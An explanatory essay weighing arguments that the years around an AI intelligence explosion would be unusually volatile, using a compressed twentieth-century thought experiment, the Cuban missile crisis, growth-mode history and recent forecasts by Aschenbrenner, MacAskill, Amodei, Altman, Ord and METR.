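# Would the period around an intelligence explosion be unusually volatile? The arguments and the twentieth-century analogies

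## What is being claimed, and what would "volatile" mean?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI systems so quickly that their abilities increase dramatically within months or a few years. Several people who expect one also expect the years around it to be unusually turbulent, and they compare that turbulence to the twentieth century's two world wars, atomic bomb, Cold War and collapse of the European empires. The best-known version comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he asked readers to imagine the world going through that century's political upheavals and man-made dangers "in mere years". He expected the explosion and its immediate aftermath to be among the "most volatile, tense, dangerous, and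 wildest periods ever in human history".

Aschenbrenner has a financial stake in part of this. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, he launched a hedge fund in 2024 under the same name as the essays, and it peaked at $45 billion in assets. It lost about 67% in July 2026, though NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions* reported that it was still up about 80% for the year. The fund is a bet that AI will matter enormously and soon, but not obviously a bet that the transition will be violent, so the conflict of interest is more relevant to his predicted dates than to his claim about turbulence.

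### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Aschenbrenner compares the step from AGI to superintelligence to the step from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb, which came seven years later and had about a thousand times the yield. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* defines it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Such a system would be well beyond AGI but probably somewhat short of full superintelligence.

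The idea that machines could design ever better machines goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

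Good doesn't specify how long each round of improvement would take. If each took ten years, the loop would still run, but nobody living through it would call it an explosion. Aschenbrenner gives a figure of perhaps a decade's worth of progress in AI algorithms within a single year. He also thinks the process could start before machines beat everyone at everything. They would only need to do the job of an AI researcher, which takes place almost entirely on computers, and run in very large numbers.

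People in the industry call this loop recursive self-improvement. "The singularity" is a looser name for the point at which AI advances beyond human control and comprehension. Sanders (2026) points out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that it has no agreed threshold and no set date. "Compression" here means the same amount of technological change in a much shorter calendar time.

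### Before, during and after

The period "around" an explosion has three phases, and the reasons for expecting trouble differ between them.

During the run-up, governments, companies and investors act on what they expect AI to do, so the period could be turbulent even if the explosion never came. Fortune (2025) described billions of dollars already flowing into chips, data centres and hedge funds on the conviction that AGI is imminent. Governments are also getting advice based on such expectations. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, Axios (2024) highlighted Aschenbrenner's prediction that superintelligence would become the most important defence project of the United States. Amodei has pressed for export controls on chips so that autocracies reach powerful AI some years after democracies do. A rival government that takes such plans seriously has a reason to respond now,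 whether or not the forecasts behind them are sound.

The intelligence explosion itself might look quiet from outside. Aschenbrenner expects the fastest progress to begin inside AI research, while most of the economy carries on as usual. The quick changes would be in who holds the strongest system and whether its makers still understand it. The quiet could be short, though, because he also thinks even an early superintelligence might find a way to disable a rival's military by hacking.

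In the aftermath, people (or the AI systems themselves) apply the new abilities to robotics, weapons, industry and the rest of science. Most of what readers picture when they hear the twentieth-century comparison would happen in this phase. These changes may lag behind the advances in AI. In January 2026, Amodei thought powerful AI could be one to two years away in a technical sense, and that many of its consequences for society could take a few years longer.

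There is no agreed way to tell which phase the world is in. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". According to Sanders, Altman placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity" in a podcast released on 6 December 2026, which sounds like an earlier stage.

### Three senses of "volatile"

For the comparison with the twentieth century, volatility means how many large, hard-to-predict changes in power, security and institutions happen per year, and how large they are. This excludes large changes that people can see coming, such as Britain's handover of Hong Kong to China in 1997. The two governments had settled it thirteen years earlier, so everyone had time to plan.

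One can measure such a period in three ways:

- **Frequency**: how many upheavals occur per year. The answer depends heavily on where one sets the bar. A count of world wars gives the twentieth century two, and a count of attempted coups gives it hundreds.
- **Size**: how far a single upheaval moves things. For military power a natural unit is the change in each side's chance of winning a war, and for economies it is the change in shares of world output.
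- **Reversibility**: how long it would take to undo the result, and at what cost.

A period can score high on one of these and low on another. Italy has had more than sixty governments since 1946, which is a high frequency, but most of the swings were small and the next coalition could undo them. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 was one enormous swing, and the Allies reversed it in four years with terrible loss of life. The Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire was also enormous, and no one ever reversed it. Aschenbrenner uses that conquest to show what about 500 men could do with a technological edge, but he leaves out their many thousands of indigenous allies, who make it a less clear example of technology's effect.

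In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought expect "consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions, in rapid succession", a phrase that touches on all three senses of "volatile". They call a development that forces such a decision a grand challenge. Their examples include new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that AI makes possible, races to grab resources in space, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration.

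These senses of "volatile" can conflict over time. If one state or company gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others, that would be an immense and perhaps permanent swing. Afterwards, the world might count as calm if judged only by how often upheavals occur, because no one else would be strong enough to cause them.

### Volatility, total risk and harm

Aschenbrenner puts "volatile" and "dangerous" side by side, and it is easy to read them as one claim. A toy calculation separates them. Suppose a century contains twenty crises, and each independently has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is

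1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

If the same twenty crises were packed into ten years, their frequency would rise tenfold, from one every five years to two a year, but the total risk would still be 18%. If haste made people handle each crisis worse, doubling the risk per crisis to 2%, the total would rise to about 33%. If getting through the period faster meant that only ten of the crises ever happened, at the original 1% each, the total would fall to about 10%. The numbers are invented, but they show that more crises per year need not mean greater total danger, so the two claims need separate evidence.

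A volatile period need not be harmful, since some upheavals are welcome. The end of the European empires changed who governed a large part of the world's people within a few decades, and most of those people wanted it. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that human decision-making would struggle to keep up with accelerated progress, but they say explicitly that they are not arguing that such progress would be worse than progress at the usual pace. A period with little change can also be dangerous. Two nuclear powers can deter each other for decades with hardly any change in their relationship and run a serious risk the whole time.

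### Who expects what

Aschenbrenner's forecast is among the most turbulent. He expects great speed, a decisive military advantage for whoever leads, and very little time to make good decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse share much of this forecast but emphasize what they call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up while human thought, elections, treaties and courts do not. They note that if everything sped up together, the same history would happen faster.

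Amodei has grown more worried in public over two years. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* was mostly about benefits. He predicted a "compressed 21st century", in which AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 (reproduced in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). But he was very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in a single year, in lines that Lockwood excerpted.

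By the time he wrote *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei was describing "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He sorted the dangers into five groups: AI systems with goals of their own, misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very fast change. The last group is the closest he comes to a claim about volatility alone, because he discusses it on the assumption that people have dealt with the other four. He thought a century of progress in a decade would then be "hugely positive", but that the problems it created would still arrive fast. He also thought the odds of overcoming the dangers were good if people act carefully, and acknowledged that AI may advance much more slowly than he imagines.

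In that essay Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that developers must improve AI more slowly so that risk prevention can catch up. On 30 November 2026 he announced that, as a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). He still rejects a full stop. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Amodei's plan falls far short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement.

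Altman gave the best-known statement of the opposite expectation in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote that living through the change would probably feel "impressive but manageable". He argued that exponential progress always looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back, but is "one smooth curve". He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear and people to adapt, as they did after the industrial revolution. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that the default is for everything to be "not fine".

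Altman and Aschenbrenner differ surprisingly little on speed. Altman was willing to consider a decade's worth of research being done in a year, or even in a month. They disagree about the effects of that speed, but they are mostly looking at different things. Altman's evidence concerns individuals, who were amazed by ChatGPT and then got used to it, while Aschenbrenner is thinking of rival governments and their armies. Both could be right, because people could adapt easily even while states behaved badly.

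Altman has since attached conditions. On 30 November 2026 he called for limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence can get, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, adds that the proposal would require safeguards before each step up. A week later, on the podcast, Altman said his confidence that full recursive self-improvement would go without mishap was "not super-high". He is still hopeful. In a Chinese transcript of the same conversation, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), he expects that if all goes well the experience will be closer to the Renaissance than to the Industrial Revolution. But the Renaissance was not calm either, since it included the Italian Wars and the Reformation.

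The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that change will be so fast, at least outside the laboratory. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and habits change slowly. If they are right, there may be no compressed period, although mistaken beliefs could still cause a volatile run-up.

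Others think there is too little evidence to forecast in either direction, because history has only a few comparable episodes and none of them involved machines that do research. Altman sometimes comes close to this view. In the Chinese transcript he says that people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly accurately (which overstates how well they did), that in 2020 they could see roughly as far as 2025, and that he now cannot make a confident judgement about 2029. This unpredictability is part of what makes a period volatile, but it also makes it hard for anyone, including Aschenbrenner, to know beforehand how volatile the period will be.

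## What would the twentieth century look like in ten years?

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* develops the comparison with the twentieth century much more fully than Aschenbrenner, who gave it only a few lines. They list what happened between 1925 and 2025 and ask readers to imagine all of it happening in the ten years after 1925. The list includes inventions such as the atomic bomb, penicillin and the internet, as well as political movements and ideas such as fascism, decolonisation and second-wave feminism.

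To find the new date of an event, take the time between the start of 1925 and the event, divide it by ten, and count forward from 1925 again:

new date = 1925 + (old date − 1925) / 10

Apollo 11 landed on the moon in July 1969, about 44.5 years after the start of 1925. A tenth of that is just under four and a half years, so on the compressed timeline the landing happens in mid-1929. Durations shrink by the same factor. The six years of the Second World War become a little over seven months, and the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis become about 31 hours.

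| Event | Actual date | Compressed date |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street crash | October 1929 | June 1925 |
| Hitler becomes chancellor | January 1933 | October 1925 |
| Germany invades Poland | September 1939 | June 1926 |
| Hiroshima | August 1945 | January 1927 |
| Sputnik, the first satellite | October 1957 | April 1928 |
| Independence of the Congo | June 1960 | July 1928 |
| Cuban missile crisis | October 1962 | October 1928 |
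| Moon landing | July 1969 | June 1929 |
| Fall of the Berlin Wall | November 1989 | June 1931 |
| Release of ChatGPT | November 2022 | October 1934 |

The Normandy landings would come 91 days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that 30 newly independent states would form within a year, and that the world would come close to nuclear war by accident more than once a year on average. They also put around 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first bomb test. That figure is slightly low, since dividing the real interval by ten gives about 240 days, but the difference doesn't affect their argument.

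Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* has two shorter thought experiments. The first imagines the technology of the twentieth century arriving in less than a decade, so that people who had thought flight impossible would see a man on the moon and intercontinental missiles within a few years. He expects the 2030s to look like that across science and technology. At a tenfold speed-up, it would take about five and a half years to get from the Wright brothers to the first intercontinental missile, and another year or so to reach the moon. The second, later in the chapter, does the same for the century's politics. He doesn't explain how faster technology would speed up politics, adding only that people would have "extremely scarce time to make the right decisions". His century also includes the First World War and the Russian Revolution, which a century starting in 1925 leaves out.

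MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of change in a decade may be an underestimate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said it could be several centuries, or even a thousand years. He compared this to a mediaeval king having to upgrade from bows and arrows to atomic weapons while learning that he is descended from monkeys.

### Why the argument needs some things to stay slow

The compressed century is impossible if taken literally, because some of its main figures would be too young for their roles or not yet born. John F. Kennedy is eleven in October 1928, when he should be confronting Khrushchev. Patrice Lumumba leads the Congo to independence a few weeks after his third birthday. Neil Armstrong walks on the moon more than a year before he is born.

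If people also grew up, thought, talked and aged ten times faster, Kennedy would fit thirteen days' worth of thought into his 31 hours and would not feel hurried. If clocks ran faster too, nobody living through the speed-up could tell. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a uniform speed-up would leave the course of history unchanged, and MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that whether it would mean anything is a philosophical question.

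So the argument depends entirely on asymmetric acceleration, with people and institutions keeping their old pace. American presidential terms show how large the mismatch could get. On the ordinary electoral calendar, Calvin Coolidge stays in office until March 1929, which corresponds to September 1966 in the compressed history. He would have to deal with the Wall Street crash, Hitler, Pearl Harbor, Hiroshima, the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis, with no presidential election between the first and the last. Herbert Hoover would then face everything from the moon landing to the invasion of Iraq.

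MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine technology advancing between 1925 and 2025 exactly as it did, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of an ordinary waking day. Over the thirteen days of the missile crisis, Kennedy and his advisers would each have had about 22 hours of conscious thought. This is equivalent to speeding up technology tenfold, because only the speed of technological change relative to human thought matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that with less time to understand each development and more pressure to act, "the odds of a major fumble would go up".

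In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn coined the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in material conditions and the adjustment of customs and laws to it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI. It calculates that AI progress is not yet strong enough to sustain its own acceleration, but suggests that if it became so, regulators, legal frameworks and democratic procedures might fall behind. It also suggests that the cost of adjusting, for instance for workers who have to change jobs, may rise with the speed of the change. Apart from lag, it raises the possibility that a burst of new technology could give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture the institutions meant to restrain them.

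### Robert Kennedy's twenty-four hours

MacAskill and Moorhouse's historical evidence that hurry would have changed decisions is a single remark by Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, who took part in the White House deliberations over Cuba. Kennedy, in *Thirteen Days* (1969), wrote that if the group had had to decide in 24 hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks". (They misquote this as "far more risks".)

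They also leave out that he was imagining deliberations that were public as well as short, so he was praising secrecy as much as time. He then added, with some surprise, that leaders do have enough time "on most occasions of great crisis", which is a less alarming view than the quotation alone suggests.

The memoir also needs some care as a source. *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis (2007)* traces the heroic picture of his role to this book, which the president's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, helped put together. The first person outside the group of advisers to hear the secret recordings of their meetings wrote for History News Network that he had assumed the book was reliable, but the first tape made him doubt it.

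The president also made this point about time himself two months after the crisis, in a broadcast transcribed as The American Presidency Project's *Television and Radio Interview* (1962). He doubted that he and his advisers would have chosen as prudently if they had had to act in the first 24 hours. Over five or six days, he said, the roughly fifteen people he consulted had often changed their views. As a rough comparison, several members of Congress, who saw the evidence only at the end of those days, proposed a different course, and he thought they would probably have come to agree with his if they had gone through the same process. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, writes in the Christian Science Monitor's *Fifty years after Cuban missile crisis* (2012) that Robert Kennedy had no doubt his brother would have ordered an air strike and then an invasion if forced to choose within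 48 hours.

Both Kennedys were defending a decision that had worked, and nobody can check what they would have decided on the second day. Still, the president was describing changes of mind he had watched happen, and a shift away from bombing during those days is what we would expect if time helped, so this is decent evidence about one crisis. In the compressed century, those five or six days of deliberation would become 12 to 14 hours, about half the time Robert Kennedy already thought dangerously short.

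### Which events would actually come sooner?

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the century's discoveries led to huge social changes, and then ask the reader to imagine those changes happening ten times faster too. They assume this political acceleration rather than deriving it from the faster technology. That is reasonable in a thought experiment, but it matters a good deal to anyone using it as a forecast.

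Some of the events on the list depended mainly on a technical advance. Nobody could build an atomic bomb before physicists discovered fission, or launch a satellite without a large enough rocket. Faster research would bring these events forward, though not automatically. The United States built the bomb in three years because it was at war, and it went to the moon because it was competing with the Soviet Union. In a peaceful 1926, the physics might have been understood for years before any government paid for the factories.

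Other events depended on people growing up, organizing and persuading one another, and more research would not have made a generation grow up any sooner. Independence movements needed leaders who had grown up under colonial rule, gone to school, met one another and built parties. The Second World War also helped them by exhausting the European powers. Second-wave feminism drew on women who had gone to college in large numbers and then found careers closed to them. The contraceptive pill helped, but campaigners still had to persuade people. Swiss men did not grant women the vote in national elections until 1971, two years after the first moon landing.

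Fascism and the Depression are mixed cases. Fascism didn't depend on new machines or a new generation, since Mussolini was already governing Italy in 1925 and Hitler published the first volume of *Mein Kampf* that July. But in Germany it needed a crisis. The Nazis won 2.6% of the vote in 1928 and about 37% in July 1932, so public opinion can shift greatly in four years without a technological explosion. The Depression spread through bank runs, collapsing trade and the gold standard, and its speed depended on frightened depositors and central bankers. A burst of new technology might have brought on a slump earlier by ruining old industries, or it might have produced a boom big enough to prevent one.

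Now suppose that only technology speeds up and everything else keeps its real date. By the same rule, technology in January 1933 has reached the level of late 2005. Hitler comes to power in a world with hydrogen bombs, satellite navigation and genetic engineering. Britain and France still rule most of Africa, and the League of Nations has to handle arms control. If the Second World War still begins in 1939, the countries fighting it could have had nuclear weapons for twelve years. Deterrence might have prevented the war, or the war might have killed most of the people in Europe, and we can't tell which from this thought experiment.

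All the inventions still arrive in this decade, but unlike in the original story, the political upheavals don't come with them in the same order, and some may not happen at all. Governments from the 1920s, with the laws and habits of that time, have to manage technology from eighty years later. So the thought experiment supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim about decision-making much better than it supports Aschenbrenner's picture of a century's upheavals packed into a few years.

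A separate problem with the 31-hour missile crisis is that faster research shortens the wait between inventions but does not by itself shorten a confrontation. Soviet ships would not have sailed to Cuba any faster in a world with ten times as many physicists, and the crews on the island would still have needed time to finish the missile sites. Kennedy would still have had roughly thirteen days, although the next crisis might have come sooner. Confrontations get shorter when the weapons themselves act faster. Ballistic missiles, for example, cut the time for a nuclear attack from the hours a bomber needed to about half an hour. AI could well shorten confrontations too, perhaps through automated cyberattacks, but that would be because of what the weapons do, not how quickly people invented them.

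### What happens to slow processes when technology doesn't wait

If technology advances faster than human processes, those processes may finish late. In a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine. The US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on emergency authorisation almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the agency has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings, a rule that wasn't designed with a pandemic in mind. The harm from such a delay depends on what happens in the meantime, which in a pandemic includes deaths.

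People can also cut the slow process short. The Belgian Congo is a good example because no new technology caused the speedup. In December 1955, Jef Van Bilsen published a thirty-year plan for the political emancipation of Belgian Africa. *Het manifest Conscience Africaine (1956) en de onafhankelijkheid van Congo* (Mantels, 2005) describes it as the first call for a deliberate policy aimed at independence. The Congo became independent four and a half years later, in less than a sixth of the time the plan allowed.

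The demand for independence spread very quickly. *The Belgian Congo*, an article from 1959, describes independence as "a brand-new word" for the Congolese, which no African leader had dared to use in public until quite recently. By 1959 it was winning votes. Education could not expand as quickly, and in 1960 only 0.1% of the Congolese school population was in higher education, compared with 0.4% in the rest of Africa and 3% worldwide, according to EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history.

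The usual version of this story, in which the country had only sixteen university graduates, exaggerates the problem. *Congo's Independence Struggle Viewed Fifty Years Later* points out that about 3,000 Congolese had attended Catholic seminaries, where they received a rigorous education that included Latin and Greek. But few of them had experience running a ministry or commanding soldiers. The army mutinied within a week of independence, and the mineral-rich province of Katanga declared its secession a few days later. Belgian intervention and the Cold War had a lot to do with what followed, so haste was not the only cause. Still, the Congo shows that human processes run at different speeds. People can take up a demand in months, but training judges and officers takes many years, and a country can get into trouble in the meantime even if its technology hardly changes.

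The third possibility is that leaders decide on time but without thinking it through first, as the Kennedys feared. This may be the most worrying of the three because an air strike can't be undone, whereas a late authorisation still arrives and a country can train officials after independence.

The comparison with 1925 also leaves out that AI might do much of a politician's thinking, which none of the inventions on the list could do. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that superintelligent advisers could help a lot, but they expect the speed of human brains and the timetables of institutions to remain a limit. Research would also accelerate unevenly, which MacAskill told 80,000 Hours was the most important difference between the thought experiment and what he expects. He thought mathematics and computer science could race ahead, while an ideal trial of how diet affects lifespan would still take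 about 70 years.

### Faster is not the same as worse

MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that very fast progress would pose distinctive problems, not that it would be worse than slower progress. Someone could believe that leaders would make more mistakes in the compressed century and still prefer it because its benefits would come sooner. In the compressed version, penicillin reaches ordinary patients around the start of 1927, in time to treat many people who in reality died of infected wounds in the 1930s.

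MacAskill goes further than the paper. He told 80,000 Hours that he expects an intelligence explosion to be too fast and recommends slowing it down. He suggested that the best rate of economic growth might be about 10% a year, roughly China's rate at its peak.

In an online discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, one of its authors ranked a competent, well-prepared society that keeps making discoveries above one that indefinitely stops the kinds of research that could turn up dangerous surprises. A poorly prepared society that learns a great many new things all at once ranked last.

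## How fast would change come, and how soon would it reach the world?

The compressed century assumes a tenfold speed-up of technology. For anything like that to happen, AI would have to invent things much faster than people do now, and people would then have to put those inventions to use. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention into wide and effective use, has usually taken much longer than invention. People who expect an explosion write mostly about invention, while people who doubt it write mostly about diffusion, so both could be right about the stage they discuss.

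### Counting researchers

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They also estimate that the cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Multiplied together, these trends could increase the number of AIs doing research 25-fold a year, even if none of them became smarter.

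Growth like this is easy to miss at first. Suppose AI does 1% as much research as people do. After one year it would do about a quarter as much as people, after two years about six times as much, and after three years about 140 times as much.

Progress would not rise in proportion to research effort, because discoveries get harder once the easy ones are gone and because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take at least a 600-fold increase in research effort over that decade. A rough calculation gives a similar number. Effort growing at 4% a year increases about 50-fold in a century, and all of that growth would have to fit into the decade. Researchers would also have to finish each stage in a tenth of the time, which takes at least ten times as many of them, for a total of about 500-fold.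 In the paper's conservative scenario, AI effort grows fivefold a year for the ten years after it matches human effort, or roughly ten-million-fold in total, which is far more than required.

The calculation's weak point is what it counts as a researcher. The paper cites, as evidence for falling costs, a model that beat GPT-3.5 on a broad exam-style test at a five-hundredth of the price, less than three years later. But the price of a given exam score is only a rough guide to the cost of doing research. The calculation also doesn't show when AI will be able to do nearly all the thinking that research requires. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought this was "fairly likely" to happen within a decade or two.

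Aschenbrenner's version covers only AI research. AI algorithms had been getting about three times more efficient each year, so a decade of progress would make them about 100,000 times more efficient. He thought the leading companies might run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers by around 2027, roughly a million times the research effort at the time. He argued that this should be enough to speed up progress tenfold, which would fit a decade of progress into a year. It might be, but only if all those researchers could stay useful while sharing a limited supply of chips.

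### Has growth jumped before?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) that the world economy has passed through a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. Aschenbrenner reprinted this version of his table:

| Growth mode | Dominant from about | Time for world output to double |
|---|---|---|
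| Hunting | 2,000,000 BC | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years |
| Science and commerce | 1730 | 58 years |
| Industry | 1903 | 15 years |

If growth has jumped several times, another jump is less far-fetched than it sounds. But the table is almost useless for predicting how big the next one would be. Growth became about 270 times faster with the move to farming, but only about four times faster with the move to industry. The world economy would double every three weeks after another jump like the first, and every four years after another like the second. There are only three jumps to learn from, and the figures for the distant past are largely guesswork.

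Others expect change to speed up smoothly rather than jump. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the human population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. More people produced more ideas, and the resulting technology could feed more people. If this loop continued unchecked, population would become infinite on a definite date. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and calculated the date as Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and the world population is a little over eight billion.

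The curve failed because people who grew richer began to have fewer children. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has fallen since. Those who expect explosive growth reply that AI could restore the feedback loop, since a company that earns more from its AI researchers can buy more chips to run more AI researchers. The mechanism is coherent, but we can't tell from long-run history whether it will work.

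### What could hold research back?

The philosopher David Thorstad collects the main objections in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). One is that ideas get harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. MacAskill and Moorhouse already allow for this in their 600-fold figure, and at the growth rate they assume, AI research effort would increase 18-fold in less than a year. The objection is more serious for the loop in which AI improves AI. If the first generation of AI researchers doubled the performance of the next, but that generation managed only a 1.5-fold gain, and the gains kept shrinking, the explosion would die out. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance that the loop speeds up at roughly even.

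Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. A laboratory that gained a million AI researchers would not have proportionally more chips, so most of the new researchers would have to wait to run their experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect each experiment to become much more informative, because AI could do the equivalent of millions of years of work choosing and analysing the best ones. Aschenbrenner adds that researchers can test many ideas on small models and avoid wasting large runs on bugs. These replies seem right, but nobody knows how far careful planning can replace trying things out.

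Some tasks may be impossible to automate. If AI makes 90% of a research project instantaneous and the other 10% takes as long as before, the project goes ten times faster, however capable the AI is. If 20% can't be automated, the limit is five times faster. People can shorten the remaining work by running trials in parallel or replacing them with simulations, but a trial that has to follow patients for five years will still take that long.

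MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine did not advance. This answer supports their forecast but weakens the comparison with the last century. A hundred years of progress in mathematics and theoretical economics would not disrupt governments as much as a hundred years that also brought the atomic bomb, antibiotics and television.

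Thorstad also argues that ability rises much more slowly than the resources invested in it. In chess, for example, exponentially growing computing power has brought only steady gains in rating points. But Ord points out that the chess rating scale is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent. Because there is no agreed unit of intelligence, it is hard to tell from the shape of a curve whether returns are diminishing.

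The best direct evidence so far comes from one company, Anthropic. A small team from the evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research there, and published its findings as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

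The speed-up estimate is highly uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4-fold when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Even a twofold speed-up, though well short of tenfold, is hard to reconcile with the view that a chip shortage leaves AI researchers with nothing useful to do.

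### How short can one round be?

Many models of the feedback loop use the equation

dA/dt = k·Aʳ

where A is some measure of AI ability, k is a constant and r describes how strongly ability feeds back into progress. If r is exactly 1, ability doubles at regular intervals. If r is greater than 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and the curve reaches infinity on a particular date, as von Foerster's did. Nobody in the field seems to believe in infinite ability, and they take the infinity to mean that the equation stops applying at some point.

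Ord thinks this equation makes an explosion look too easy, because it treats improvement as continuous. In reality a company has to finish building a better system before that system can help with the next one. He calls the length of one round the generation time. In a toy model that he takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers work on making computers faster, and they run on those same computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years:

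2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

But if every round takes at least, say, three months, there are at most four rounds a year, and ability never becomes infinite. It would still grow 16-fold a year if it doubled in each round. Ord shows that, however large the gain in each round, the curve can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shorten towards zero quickly enough.

He thinks it is highly unlikely to be able to shrink that far. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but designing a better way to train the model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system and would probably stop producing gains unless the slower ones also made progress. He sketches a plausible course in which growth speeds up as AI takes over the research, settles at a high but steady rate once the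 rounds can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

This makes the most extreme versions of an explosion less likely without making the transition slow. Ord says that even running ordinary AI research ten times faster would bring many of the dangers, since each year would bring a decade of progress. He warns that larger jumps between models would give people fewer chances to learn from systems of intermediate power. He also shows that people can't tell for certain from measurements over a limited period whether an explosion is under way.

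### Where the forecasts stand

The forecasts of 2024 are now old enough to check in part. That June, Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible and expected worldwide investment in AI to pass $1 trillion a year by then. His investment forecast looks good. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that five large American technology companies made over $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, more than four times the 2020 figure. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, though not all of that is for AI. In October 2024, Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. With three weeks of 2026 left, no one has released a system that clearly meets his definition. Most AI researchers were more cautious than either forecaster. In a large survey published in January 2024, their combined estimate was a 50% chance that machines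 would outperform people at every task by 2047.

Forecasts from the AI Futures Project have moved later and then earlier. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They considered that the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. By early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, was late 2029. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved it earlier, to mid-2028.

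The forecasts changed most in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They all now expect this in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only even odds that it would happen before 2029. The group now also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

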